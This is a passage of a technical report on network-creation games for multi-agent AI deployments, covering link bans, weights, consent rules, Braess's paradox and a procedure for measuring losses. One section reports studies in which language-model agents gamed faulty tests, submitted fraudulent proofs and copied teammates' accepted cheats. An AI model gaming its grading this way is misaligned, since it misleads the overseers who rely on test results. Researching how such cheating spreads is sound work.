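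Links also use tokens if an agent has to read a description of everything it can connect to. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* mentions that tool definitions and results can take up more than 50,000 tokens before an agent reads its request. That covers a whole library of tools, so it overstates the tokens needed for one link. In *CypherMAS* (2026), a benchmark of groups of 25 agents, each message carried 6,200 input tokens in one setting and 10,500 in another, so 50,000 tokens equal about five to eight relayed messages. If each agent sends every peer only one message per task, α is at most about 8, well below n = 25. Loading definitions only when an agent needs them lowers α further. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* gives an example where this cuts token use from 150,000 to 2,000, less than a single relayed message.

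The same benchmark suggests that long routes cost more than they do in the model. Runs on a chain or a ring cost roughly ten times as much as runs on a star, and up to 55 times as much for one language model. With 25 agents, the total distance between agents is only 3.4 times as large in a ring as in a star, and 4.5 times as large in a chain. The extra cost arises because every agent along the route reprocesses its full conversation history. When steps are this expensive, agents have more reason to add shortcuts, but those still stuck on long detours also incur higher costs.

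Links could be expensive if they require human work, such as a security team reviewing each channel or two firms signing a contract before their agents can talk. For an agent that sends only a few hundred messages a month, a link like this may well cost more than an extra step on every message. Restrictions tend to come with such reviews, so deployments with sparse permission graphs may also have high link prices.

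The loss can also nearly disappear when a step is a small enough burden compared with a link, as when relays forward messages mechanically, without running a model. *ProtocolBench* (2025) measured an average of 0.8 milliseconds to route a message this way on a single machine. With steps this fast, α may be far above n². For 20 agents at α = 4,000, the third upper bound limits the loss from selfishness to less than 5%, whichever links are permitted.

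## Choosing between a ban, a higher price and a consent rule

An operator who wants fewer links between certain agents can ban those links, make them more expensive, or require both agents to agree and pay. All the results here apply to the sum-distance game. In that game, the loss from selfishness grows no faster than √α under bans alone or a consent rule alone, but it can grow in proportion to α if the operator gives links different weights.

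### Weights and surcharges

In *Geometric Network Creation Games*, Bilò and colleagues give every possible link a weight w. The link costs its buyer α·w and has length w, and the distance between two agents is the total weight along the shortest route. A ban gives a link infinite weight, and a graded rule gives links different finite weights.

A link's weight sets both its price and its length, so the model fits a channel that is both harder to set up and slower to use, such as one that passes through a human reviewer. It does not fit a surcharge, such as a registration fee, that raises a link's price without slowing its messages.

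An example with three agents, A, B and C, shows why the difference matters. Suppose α is 6, A and B are linked, and A has bought a link to C. The operator wants to discourage the link between A and C, while the other two possible links keep weight 1.

| Rule for the link A–C | Its price | Its length | Worst equilibrium | Best network | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 1 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
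| Weight 3 | 18 | 3 | 40 | 20 | 2 |
| Weight 10 | 60 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Surcharge only | 18 | 1 | 32 | 20 | 1.6 |
| Surcharge only | 60 | 1 | 74 | 20 | 3.7 |
| Ban | – | – | 20 | 20 | 1 |

At weight 3, A keeps its link because it has no other route to C. C could buy a link to B for 6, but that would save C only 4 and B only 3. At weight 10, a link to B would save C 18, so C buys it, and A then drops its expensive link.

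A surcharge gives B and C no such reason to act. The surcharged link is as short as before, so a link between B and C would save its buyer only one step, however much A pays. The loss therefore grows without limit as the surcharge rises, and the bounds for weighted links do not apply. This assumes that the surcharge uses up real resources, such as staff time. If it is an internal fee that the operator collects, no resources are lost and the network still costs the group 20.

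A surcharge, unlike a ban, still guarantees a limit on the distance between two unlinked agents. If the missing link would cost p, they are at most 2√p + 1 steps apart, by the same argument as when all prices are equal.

### How large the loss from graded weights can be

Weights are metric if no direct link weighs more than a detour through other agents. Bilò and colleagues proved that the price of anarchy for metric weights is (α+2)/2, which is 4 at α = 6. To prove the upper bound, they compare each pair of agents' cost in the equilibrium with that pair's cost in the best network. A pair's cost is the price of the link between them, if there is one, plus twice the distance between them.

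- **Linked in the equilibrium.** The pair costs (α+2)w. It costs at least 2w in the best network, because no route is shorter than the direct link.
- **Linked only in the best network.** The pair costs (α+2)w there. In the equilibrium the two agents are at most (α+1)w apart, or one of them would buy the link, so the pair costs less than twice as much.
- **Linked in neither.** The best route between them passes through some third agent. Neither of the two gains by linking to that agent, and adding these two conditions gives the ratio (α+2)/2 again.

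To see how agents can lose this much, suppose the link between a hub and each of 18 workers has weight 1/3, and the link between the hub and a remote agent has weight 1. Every other link's weight equals the length of the route through the hub, so it is 2/3 between two workers and 4/3 between a worker and the remote agent. At α = 6, the best network is a star around the hub, which costs 308. If the remote agent has instead bought links to everyone, the network is stable but costs 1,100, or 3.6 times as much. A worker could buy a link to the hub for 2, but this would shorten only its distance to the hub, saving it exactly 2. With more workers, the ratio approaches 4.

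Weights that reflect physical distance do not prevent such losses. *Efficiency and Stability in Euclidean Network Design* (Friedemann, Lenzner and colleagues, 2021) proves that the loss can grow like α^(2/3) even if the agents are points on a line. It also proves an upper bound of 2(α+1) for arbitrary weights, including non-metric ones. Since metric weights already allow a loss of (α+2)/2, the worst loss for arbitrary weights is of order α.

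The loss is much smaller if the operator uses only the weights 1 and 2 and links are cheap. Bilò and colleagues proved that the price of anarchy is then:

- 1 for α below 1/2.
- 3/(α+2) for α from 1/2 up to but not including 1, so at most 1.2.
- 3/2 at α = 1.

When α is below 1, agents build every link of weight 1. The loss comes from pairs that are three steps apart over these links. A direct link of weight 2 would save each of them one step, but it costs its buyer 2α, so neither has a reason to buy it when α is at least 1/2. At α = 1, agents may also leave out links of weight 1, because buying one may save them no more than it costs. In the supply chain of 20 agents, where a step costs $5 a month, these bounds apply only if a link of weight 1 costs at most $5. At higher prices, the bound for weights 1 and 2 is O(√α), as it is for bans.

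These results favour a graded rule with a few levels set close together. The costs of any two stars on the same agents differ by at most a factor of the highest weight divided by the lowest. In the example with the remote agent, each worker's link weighs four times as much in the bad star as in the good one, and this accounts for almost all of the loss.

An operator can also choose the network the agents start on. When the weights are straight-line distances, Friedemann and colleagues describe a fast algorithm that builds a network whose cost is within a factor of O(α^(2/3)) of the optimum. No agent in it can reduce its cost by more than a factor of the same order. If α is at most the cube root of n, both factors are constant. Agents may still benefit from changing their links, and it is not known whether every set of weights has an exact equilibrium.

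### When both ends must agree and pay

In the bilateral game, which Jacomo Corbo and David Parkes introduced in 2005, the two agents joined by a link each pay α. Nash equilibrium is a poor test of stability here because no agent can add a link alone, so even the empty network is an equilibrium. Researchers instead use pairwise stability, which requires that no agent gains by dropping one link and no two unlinked agents would both gain by linking.

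Under a consent rule with every link allowed, the price of anarchy is Θ(min{√α, n/√α}), which peaks at about √n when α is close to n. A consent rule can therefore cause a large loss without banning any links. *The Impact of Cooperation in Bilateral Network Creation* (Friedrich, Lenzner and colleagues, 2022) credits the upper bound to Corbo and Parkes and the lower bound to Demaine and colleagues.

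A link to a well-connected agent mostly benefits the agent at the other end, so under a consent rule the well-connected agent may refuse it. Suppose 100 agents form 20 chains of five, each attached at one end to a hub, and each end of a link pays α = 25. Linking to the hub would save the agent at the far end of a chain 386 steps, but it would save the hub only 6, so the hub refuses. In any other missing link, the agent nearer the hub would save at most 25 steps, no more than it would pay, so no new link forms. This network's total cost is 63,400, compared with 25,000 for a star.

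When the link price α is well below the number of agents n, a network built from chains of about √α agents costs roughly √α/2 times as much as the best network. With about 10,000 agents and a price just above 2n, a network built from chains of 141 agents costs about 24 times as much as the best one. Without the consent rule, every equilibrium at that price costs at most five times as much as the best network.

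The supply chain shows the effect in a small group. Its permission graph and traffic stay the same, but the agents at each end of a link now pay $30 a month each, equivalent to 6 steps. The four agents in a firm can then settle into a chain with the gateway at one end. A direct link between the gateway and the last agent would save the last agent at least 34 steps but the gateway only 2, so the gateway would not agree to it.

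| Who pays for a link in the supply chain | Worst stable network | Best permitted network | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One end pays $30, no consent | 1,196 | 1,040 | 1.15 |
| Both ends agree and pay $15 each | 1,530 | 1,040 | 1.47 |
| Both ends agree and pay $30 each | 1,800 | 1,190 | 1.51 |

Most of the increase comes from giving a veto to an agent that must pay for a link it barely needs, since splitting the original $30 is nearly as bad as adding a second payment. If the requesting agent pays the whole price and the other only approves the link, for example by checking the caller's authorization, the approving agent loses nothing in the model. It therefore accepts every link, and the outcome is the same as without the consent rule. In practice, it may refuse because of extra traffic or a security risk, which the social cost leaves out.

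### Swaps and coalitions

Pairwise stability allows agents to change only one link at a time, which rules out swapping one link for another. If swaps were allowed, the hub in the network of chains could replace its link to the first agent in a chain with a link to the third. The hub would pay no more and save 4 steps, and the third agent would pay 25 and save 192 steps. If all 20 chains made this swap, the total cost would fall from 63,400 to 48,040.

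Friedrich and colleagues proved that when agents can make such swaps, a stable tree costs at most 2 + 2 log₂ α times as much as the best network. If any three agents can change their links together, a stable tree costs at most 25 times the optimum, whatever the price. The third agent helps because a well-connected agent that would refuse an extra link may accept a swap if the new partner also links to another distant branch. Friedrich and colleagues advise designers to build swaps or three-way agreements into the protocol. A protocol for AI agents would support swaps by letting a single request close one link and open another. It is an open question whether these bounds hold for networks with cycles.

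For networks of every shape, they studied equilibria in which no coalition of any size can make all its members better off. Suppose there is a network in which every agent's cost is at most c. Then at least one agent in any such equilibrium must also have a cost of at most c, because otherwise all the agents would switch to that network together. That agent's low cost limits the whole group's cost, because the price of anarchy is at most (α + that agent's total distance) ÷ (α + n − 1).

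Friedrich and colleagues use balanced trees as the alternative network and obtain a bound of 5 when α is at least n log₂ n, and a constant bound when α is at most n^(1−ε). Between these ranges, their bound grows more slowly than log n. When all links have the same weight, full cooperation therefore removes most of the loss that the consent rule causes.

### Consent on weighted links

Cooperation helps less if links have arbitrary weights. Gawendowicz and colleagues proved that the price of anarchy is then at least α+1, even if coalitions of any size can form, and at most 2(α+1).

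An example with three agents shows why. Let α be 6, and suppose A and B share a free link of weight 0. A is linked to C at weight 7, while B could link to C at weight 1. The current network costs 112, and replacing the heavy link with the light one would cut this to 16. But B would pay 6 for the new link and save exactly 6, so it has no reason to agree. A and C each pay 42 for the heavy link and would gain by covering B's share, but members of a coalition in this model cannot pay one another. Pooled payments, which reduce the loss under bans, would solve this problem.

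Cooperation is more useful when the weights are metric. Gawendowicz and colleagues proved that, for α up to n, the loss can still grow in proportion to α under pairwise consent, but is Θ(√α) if groups can propose and build links jointly.

Letting agents agree to each other's proposals may not be enough, because a proposer can only offer links to itself. In the earlier example with the workers, the hub and the remote agent, suppose there are now 198 workers, α = 36, and everyone else is linked only to the remote agent. Any agent that dropped this link could afford at most three new ones. Each new partner would pay at least 12 for its link and save at most 6, so it would refuse.

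A joint plan can benefit everyone who takes part. Under this plan, the hub links to 22 workers, each of those workers links to eight of the other 176, and all the workers drop their links to the remote agent.

- **The hub** pays 264 more and reduces its total distance by about 279.
- **Each of the 22 workers** pays 156 more and reduces its total distance by 284.
- **Each of the other 176** pays 24 less and also reduces its total distance.

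The total cost falls from 124,550 to 81,357, though a star around the hub would cost only 31,490. The hub agrees because its 22 partners link to the other workers at the same time. Without the partners' links to those workers, the hub would still pay 264 but save only 44.

The general proof uses a similar plan. Agents near the centre first form a shallow tree. Each agent at a moderate distance then builds one link to an agent in the tree, and no agent in the tree has to accept more than two of these links. Each gains from the links that all the others build.

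Gawendowicz and colleagues proved that joint proposals do better than pairwise consent, but not that they do better than proposals from a single agent to many partners. For single proposers, the loss is at least of order √α and at most α+1, and the researchers conjecture that it may be as low as O(√α). The proven bound for joint proposals also has a very large constant. It limits total distances to 380√α times the optimum, which is lower than α+1 only when α is above about 144,000. Because α can be at most n here, the theorem gives deployments smaller than that no better guarantee than pairwise consent does.

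### Comparing the rules at one link price

At α = 100, the known bounds on the worst loss from selfishness depend strongly on group size. Where a range is given, some choice of weights or stable network reaches at least the lower figure, and none exceeds the upper one.

| Rule | 20 agents | Very large group |
|---|---|---|
| Every link allowed, one end pays | At most 2.5 | At most 4 |
| Some links banned, one end pays | At most 2.5 | At most 42 |
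| Metric weights, one end pays | 14 to 51 | 51 |
| Arbitrary weights, one end pays | 14 to 202 | 51 to 202 |
| Every link allowed, both ends pay | At most 1.7 | 5.5 to 21 |
| Arbitrary weights, both ends pay | 101 to 202 | 101 to 202 |

For 20 agents with expensive links, bans give a much better guarantee than widely spread weights, because unequal weights allow agents to settle on heavy links when much lighter ones would work. In very large groups, the worst metric weights are certain to cause a larger loss than the worst bans once the link price α is above about 68. Below that price, we can't tell from the bounds which loss is larger.

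If an operator never wants a link used, these results suggest that banning it is better than giving it a very high weight, provided the remaining links allow short routes. If the operator wants to keep the link available at a higher price, a weight close to those of the other links is safer. A consent rule makes most sense where the link puts the receiving agent at risk, and it does the least damage if the requester pays for the link.

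These comparisons do not apply to agents that care only about their farthest peer. They are also worst-case comparisons, so a particular graded rule may perform better than a particular ban even at high prices.

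## Checking whether a restriction makes the outcome better

In a link-building game, a restriction can help selfish agents by ruling out bad equilibria. At α = 6, for example, 18 agents can settle on a network with a core of three and a total cost of 834, while a rule that permits only links to one hub guarantees a star, with a total cost of 680. But an extra link never slows anyone down in these games, because a route takes the same number of steps however many messages use it. The games leave out harms that real links can do, such as overloading a busy service, exposing agents to one another's bad behaviour, or creating monitoring work for someone who didn't choose them. If these harms are large enough, everyone may be better off with fewer links.

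### Braess's paradox

The best-known case of a harmful link is Braess's paradox, from 1968, in which removing a road shortens everyone's journey. *On Information Controls* (Gu and Zhang, 2026) cites it as a typical example in arguing that more information does not always make players in a game better off. In the example, one unit of traffic, made up of many drivers, can take either of two routes. The upper route starts with a narrow road, where the travel time equals the share of drivers on it, and ends with a wide road that always takes 1. The lower route has a wide road first and a narrow road second. The drivers split evenly, and each journey takes 0.5 + 1 = 1.5.

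Suppose the city adds an instant link from the end of the first narrow road to the start of the second, so that drivers can take both narrow roads. Since a narrow road never takes longer than 1, nobody has a reason to use a wide road. All the drivers take both narrow roads, and each spends 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. If the city closed the link, each driver's time would fall back to 1.5.

With the link open, the best arrangement is still the even split at 1.5, so the price of anarchy is 2 ÷ 1.5, or 1.33. Closing the link lowers it to 1 and cuts every driver's time by a quarter. Banning the shortcuts for the 101 agents on a line also lowered the price of anarchy to 1 but left their worst equilibrium at 8,500. An operator can tell these cases apart only by comparing the costs themselves.

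Agents could have the same problem if each job needs a search and then a review. Suppose they can choose, for each step, between a popular service that slows down under load and a slow one with a constant delay. If the rules let each job use only one popular service, the jobs split between the popular search service and the popular review service. If the rules also let the popular search service pass jobs directly to the popular review service, every job might go through both and take longer.

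### Where agents share a bottleneck

The paradox requires a shared resource that slows down as more agents use it. Agents on one account often share a model provider's rate limit, so a burst of calls from one can delay the others. Requests to a popular tool may have to wait in a queue. An orchestrator at the hub of a star network can also be a bottleneck. If 20 agents in such a network all message one another equally often, the hub relays 90% of the messages. The paradox does not arise if delays are the same at any load, as when a service has plenty of spare capacity.

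Congestion alone doesn't justify removing links. In the star network, direct links between the outer agents would reduce the load on the hub and save the model calls used for relaying. A link is harmful when it draws agents towards resources that are already busy.

If delays rise linearly with load, removing links can lower the total delay by at most a quarter. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan, 2025) cites the result that, in this case, selfish routing produces at most 4/3 of the optimal total delay, and no restriction can beat that optimum. The bound assumes many small users, and it fails if delays rise steeply near capacity, as they tend to do in a queue. Roughgarden's *Selfish Routing* shows that when delays can rise at any rate, removing links can improve the selfish outcome by a factor of up to n/2 in a network with n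 nodes.

The paradox may be common. *Degrading network capacity may improve performance* (Gisches and Rapoport, 2010) describes a proof by Valiant and Roughgarden for large random networks with random linear delays. The proof shows that the probability that removing some routes would reduce travel time approaches one as the network grows.

Finding the harmful links is difficult. Detecting the paradox is NP-hard even with linear delays and even when it is as severe as possible, according to NTUA's lecture slides *Improving Selfish Routing* (2020). The shape of the network can sometimes rule the paradox out. *On the Hardness of Network Design for Bottleneck Routing Games* (Fotakis, 2012) shows that when a route's delay depends only on its slowest link, the paradox can't occur in a series-parallel network, which consists of parts joined end to end or side by side. If only a few links are suspect,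 an operator can switch each one off in turn and compare completion times under normal load.

### Eighteen language-model agents on two networks

*The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) tested whether language-model agents fall into Braess's paradox. Groups of 18 GPT-4o agents chose routes for 40 rounds. Using a narrow road cost an agent 10 points for every agent on it, and using a wide road cost a flat 210. Some groups had only the two basic routes, and others also had a free bridge between them.

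Without the bridge, the agents split nine and nine in equilibrium, and each has a cost of 90 + 210 = 300. With the bridge, an agent that crosses replaces a wide road costing 210 with a narrow one costing at most 180, so crossing lowers its cost whatever the others do. In equilibrium all 18 agents cross, and each has a cost of 180 + 180 = 360.

The model keeps no memory between calls, so the researchers had to include the history of the game in every prompt. They compared eight formats for this history. An agent received either the full chat or a short summary, and saw either everyone's choices or only its own. It also saw either its payoffs or its regrets, meaning how much more it would have earned on the best route in each round. The table shows how many of the 18 agents crossed the bridge in an average round.

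| What the history included | Full chat | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's choices, own payoffs | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Own choices and payoffs | 8.3 | 15.9 |
| Everyone's choices, own regrets | 9.9 | 17.4 |
| Own choices and regrets | 17.5 | 17.7 |

The game copied an experiment in *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks* (Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues, 2009), where an average of 14.8 out of 18 human players crossed. Agents that received a summary of their own choices and regrets came closer to equilibrium than the humans did, and this made them worse off. Their average route choices imply a cost of at least 357 points per round, compared with at least 336 for the humans.

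Without the bridge, the format instead affected how evenly agents split between the two routes. In the groups with summaries, about 40% of agents took the less crowded route, which implies an average cost of at least 304. With the full chat, only about 15% did, which implies an average cost of at least 344. Goodyear and colleagues noticed that agents with the full chat often considered only the previous round, which may explain the crowding. In theory, removing the bridge should lower the average cost by 60 points, but these agents lost most of that gain.

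So removing the bridge helps most when agents pursue their own interests accurately. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and more capable models may choose the bridge more reliably, whatever history they are given. But this experiment used only one model on one small network, where a simple comparison shows that crossing is best.

Extra links also raised people's costs on a less obvious network. Gisches and Rapoport had ten groups of 18 students choose among six routes for 60 rounds, then removed two links and had them choose among the four remaining routes for another 60. The average cost fell from about 230 to 198 points, compared with a predicted fall from 240 to 190. Half of the groups saw everyone's choices after each round, and half saw only how many people had shared their own route. This difference had little effect on the students' choices, whereas the history format changed GPT-4o's choices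 a great deal.

Charging for the bridge can work slightly better than removing it. Suppose any of the 18 agents that crosses must pay a fee of 105 points. An agent then gains by crossing only if the narrow road it would switch to has at most ten users, including itself, since 100 + 105 is less than 210 but 110 + 105 is more. In equilibrium exactly two agents cross, and the average cost is 297.8, compared with 300 under a ban. This average excludes the fee, which the operator collects and can return.

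Carissimo and colleagues propose steering agents with recommendations instead. In their simulations, a recommender chose which signals simple learning agents saw and led them to the best split without controlling their choices. This depends on agents responding to the signals, and fully rational agents with accurate information would ignore them and cross anyway.

### Too many messages, or too few

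Having too much to read can also overload agents. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) reports that, in teams of language-model agents with different numbers of communication links, accuracy levelled off at six links and fell beyond seven, probably because of information overload. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) says more generally that splitting work among agents helps when the benefit of giving each one less to read outweighs the information lost in passing messages on.

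Too few links can be just as harmful. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search*, studied agents that test hypotheses and share the results, so that others can discard hypotheses with the same mistake. Every surviving hypothesis branches into b new ones each round. If agents hear from too few others, wrong hypotheses multiply faster than the agents can eliminate them. For problems where one result can rule out many hypotheses, the number of neighbours each agent needs is approximately

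2L·ln b ÷ (mT),

where L is the number of separate claims that hypotheses can contain, m is the number of tests per agent in each round and T is the number of rounds.

In one task, 40 agents searched for a faulty configuration in aircraft collision-avoidance software. With L = 46, b = 2, m = 1 and T = 6, the formula gives 10.6 neighbours, so a rule that left each agent with only six permitted contacts would let wrong hypotheses accumulate. Rule-based agents behaved much as the formula predicts, but language-model agents did so only partly. Some of them did not share their results, and some copied one another's choice of what to test.

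### Cheating that spreads along links

Links can also spread reward hacking, where an agent passes by exploiting a flaw in how its work is graded. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test, so an honest agent had to fail it or report it.

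Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent had six neighbours and could see their code from the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code. Where the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

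That contrast might overstate how much the links mattered, because neighbours could have cheated for a shared reason, such as an especially tempting problem. Vaid's smaller experiments provide firmer evidence because they controlled what the agents saw. When the record of teammates' work included one cheat marked as accepted, 96% of agents running the model used in the networks cheated, compared with 44% when the record included none.

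Every agent in the large networks had the same number of neighbours, so the experiment cannot show what removing links would achieve. It does provide some evidence about how to arrange them. Cheating reached 34% of agents when links were random and 26% when an agent's neighbours were also neighbours of one another, but the experiment had little power to detect such a difference. There was no difference on a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

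An operator may be able to reduce the spread of cheating without cutting links. In the large networks, warnings from honest agents kept cheating at 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. In a smaller test with one cheater in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Rejecting bad work was less effective. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats also cheated.

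Whether an agent copies a teammate's cheat also depends on its model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. But this resistance may not carry over to other settings. Vaid notes that in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026), an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Hu and colleagues also found that agents based on small open-weight models could lead stronger ones to cheat, so a link to a weak agent can put a strong one at risk.

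Banning direct links does not help if agents share a data store. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents working on mathematical proofs. Their platform added every accepted proof to a common library, and agents that browsed it for good techniques found fraudulent proofs.

Real incidents may also make cheating look more contagious than it is. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a message board on which agents exchanged exploits. The agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have changed their behaviour less than it seems.

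### Cooperation on different networks

*NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025) tested whether the arrangement of links affects cooperation. Fifty language-model agents with assigned personalities repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma with each of their neighbours. In this game, an agent always earns more by defecting, but two agents that both cooperate earn more than two that both defect. The networks had almost the same number of links (96 or 100). The table shows the share of links on which both agents cooperated in three runs with different random starting conditions. Clustering measures how often two neighbours of an agent are linked to each other.

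| Network | Clustering | Cooperation in three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Regular: four links per agent | 0.09 | 48%, 65%, 52% |
| Small-world, 10% of links rewired at random | 0.34 | 46%, 63%, 51% |
| Small-world, 50% of links rewired at random | 0.14 | 37%, 58%, 48% |
| Scale-free: a few highly connected hubs | 0.26 | 42%, 55%, 46% |

Qiu concludes that tight clusters protect cooperation and that random shortcuts let defection spread. The two small-world networks fit this explanation, but the regular network had the most cooperation and the least clustering. It led the next network by only one or two percentage points, while results for the same network varied by as much as 21 points between runs. With another small model, Gemma, the scale-free network had the most cooperation.

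The personalities of the hubs made a larger difference. In the first run on the scale-free network, cooperation was 44% with randomly assigned personalities, 68% when Qiu gave the five best-connected agents a cooperative personality, and 28% when they had a hard-headed one. Part of the difference arises because hubs take part in many of the links being counted. The main model had only three billion parameters, and the agents could not choose their links. The study is therefore weak evidence for banning shortcuts, but it suggests taking care over which agents become hubs.

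### Adding harm to the social cost

If each link causes a fixed harm h that its buyer doesn't pay for, such as the cost of monitoring it, the social cost becomes

(α + h) × number of links + sum of distances.

Suppose there are ten agents, α is 0.5 and each link costs the operator 3 to monitor. The agents ignore the monitoring cost, and because α is below 1, they build all 45 permitted links. The table compares that network with a star and a line. The last two columns show how many other agents a cheat reaches on average if it starts with a random agent and every agent that sees it copies it in the next round.

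| Network | Links | Agents' own cost | Cost with monitoring | Reached after one round | Reached after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every link | 45 | 112.5 | 247.5 | 9 | 9 |
| Star | 9 | 166.5 | 193.5 | 1.8 | 9 |
| Line | 9 | 334.5 | 361.5 | 1.8 | 3.4 |

If monitoring is free, permitting only the star raises the total cost from 112.5 to 166.5. If monitoring costs 3 per link, the same restriction lowers the total from 247.5 to 193.5. The best network changes from the complete network to the star when h, the monitoring cost per link, passes 1.5. At that point the full cost of a link is 2, and the two networks have the same total cost. A price of anarchy based only on the agents' own costs is 1 with or without the restriction, so it would not show the improvement.

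The operator could instead charge the agents for monitoring, which would raise their link price to 3.5. They would no longer build every link, and the star would be stable without a ban. But they might settle on a costlier network instead, which a rule permitting only the star would prevent.

A fixed cost per link is a poor measure of harm that keeps spreading. After one round, a cheat reaches far fewer agents in the star than in the complete network. After two rounds, the hub has passed it to everyone, so the star no longer has an advantage. A hub can spread other problems in the same way, as it did with sensitive labels in the information-flow simulation.

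The line slows the spread, but it raises the agents' cost by 222 compared with the complete network. If two rounds pass before anyone stops the cheat, and monitoring costs are left out, the line is worth the extra cost only if each agent reached causes at least about 40 of damage. A star whose hub neither copies cheats nor passes them on would do better, because a cheat that starts with an outer agent would reach only the hub, and the agents' own cost would stay at 166.5.

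## Measuring the loss in a real system of agents

An operator who knows which links the rules permit and what a link costs can calculate both factors of the loss before changing any rule. The operator can do this by hand for a few agents, but a large group requires a search that may miss the worst stable network. The answer also depends on whether the agents choose links as selfish players would.

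### A procedure for a known permission graph

1. **Set up the game.** List the links that agents can actually open, and estimate the link price α.
2. **Find the best network without the restriction.** In the sum-distance game, this is a star if α is at least 2 and the complete network otherwise.
3. **Find the best permitted network.** Enumerate the permitted networks if there are few of them. Otherwise, search for a cheap one.
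4. **Find stable networks.** Start from many permitted networks, including the one now in use. Let one agent at a time make whichever change lowers its own cost most, until no agent can gain.
5. **Calculate both factors.** Divide the worst stable cost by the best permitted cost, and the best permitted cost by the best unrestricted cost. Report the three costs as well, and repeat step 4 with every link allowed.

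In a large system, the search may miss a cheaper network in step 3 or a costlier stable one in step 4, and either mistake makes the estimated price of anarchy too low. Dividing the cost of a known stable network by a lower bound on the cost of any permitted network gives an upper limit on the loss in that stable network. One such lower bound is the price of n−1 links plus the distances the agents would have if they built every permitted link.

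The network with every permitted link is a simple starting point for step 3. A theorem by Friedemann and colleagues implies that it costs at most α/2 + 1 times as much as the best permitted network, which is four times as much when α = 6. No agent in it can cut its own cost by more than a factor of α + 1.

### Six agents, worked by hand

Suppose agents 1 to 6 are arranged in a ring. Each may link to its two neighbours, and agents 1 and 4 may also link to each other, which gives seven permitted links. As in the supply chain, a link costs $30 a month and a step costs $5, so α is 6.

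These seven links can form 23 connected networks, but only seven different shapes.

| Shape | Networks | Links | Sum of distances | Total cost | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven links | 1 | 7 | 50 | 92 | No |
| Ring of six | 1 | 6 | 54 | 90 | Yes |
| Loop of four with a tail of two agents | 4 | 6 | 58 | 94 | No |
| Loop of four with two agents attached separately | 2 | 6 | 54 | 90 | No |
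| Agents 1 and 4 linked, each with two others attached | 1 | 5 | 58 | 88 | Yes |
| Tree with branches of one, two and two agents | 6 | 5 | 62 | 92 | Yes |
| Line of six | 8 | 5 | 70 | 100 | Yes |

The three shapes are unstable for the same reason. Each contains a loop of four agents that includes the link between agents 1 and 4. The link opposite that one saves its owner only 2 steps, so the owner drops it.

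Suppose agents 1 to 6 are linked in order. This line is stable if agents 2, 3 and 5 own all five links. These three may link only to their two neighbours, so they have no alternatives. Agent 1 could link to agent 6 or agent 4, but either link would save it exactly 6, which is what the link costs.

The worst stable network costs 100, the best permitted network costs 88, and an unrestricted star costs 80. The price of anarchy is therefore 100 ÷ 88, or 1.14, and the restriction contributes a factor of 88 ÷ 80, or 1.10. Multiplied together, these factors make the worst stable network 1.25 times as expensive as the star, at $500 a month instead of $400.

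With all 15 links allowed, the line is no longer stable. The agent that owns the middle link would gain by moving its far end one place along the line, which shortens that agent's total distance to the others by one step at no extra cost. Networks with loops aren't stable either, because in every loop some agent would gain by dropping or moving a link it owns. The stable network with the highest cost, 94, is a hub attached to two single agents and a chain of three.

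So the restriction lowers the price of anarchy from 1.18 to 1.14 but raises the worst stable cost from 94 to 100.

### Why larger systems are harder

Step 4 requires an agent's best choice of links, which is NP-hard to find in general. Bilò and colleagues proved this for the max-distance game on permission graphs, for any positive α that grows more slowly than n. In their proof, one agent may link to any of several "set" agents, each close to a few "object" agents. To stay close to every object with the fewest links, the first agent must find the smallest group of sets that covers all the objects, which is a well-known hard problem.

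Restrictions make the loss easier to calculate, and the difficulty disappears if each agent has few permitted links. An agent with k permitted links has at most 2^k choices. That is 8 for the agents with the most permissions in the example, 1,024 for an agent with ten permitted links, and about a trillion for one with 40.

Step 3 is probably hard too. In *Geometric Network Creation Games*, Bilò and colleagues strongly suspect that finding the best network is NP-hard in most versions of the game. They also proved that even deciding whether a given network is stable is NP-hard when links have weights 1 and 2.

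There may also be no stable network, though Bilò and colleagues conjecture that the max-distance game on permission graphs always has one. *Geometric Network Creation Games* listed the sum-distance case as unknown in 2020, and it appears to remain unsettled. A related game gives some reason for doubt. In *A bounded-degree network formation game*, each agent has a fixed number of links instead of a price per link, and can link only to agents on its own list. With 11 or more players, there are always lists for which the game has no equilibrium in which each agent makes a definite choice.

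### Moves that never settle

Bilò and colleagues found an endless cycle of improving moves in the max-distance game. At α = 3, ten agents form a ring, and each owns the link to the next. An eleventh agent, X, may link to any agent in the ring and has a chain of eight more agents behind it. X starts with a link to agent 1.

- **Agent 1 drops its link to agent 2.** The end of the chain is nine steps from agent 1. Without the link, agent 2 is also nine steps away, round the rest of the ring. Agent 1's longest distance stays the same, and it saves 3.
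- **X moves its link from agent 1 to agent 4.** The gap in the ring had left agent 2 ten steps from X. After the move, nobody is more than eight steps from X.
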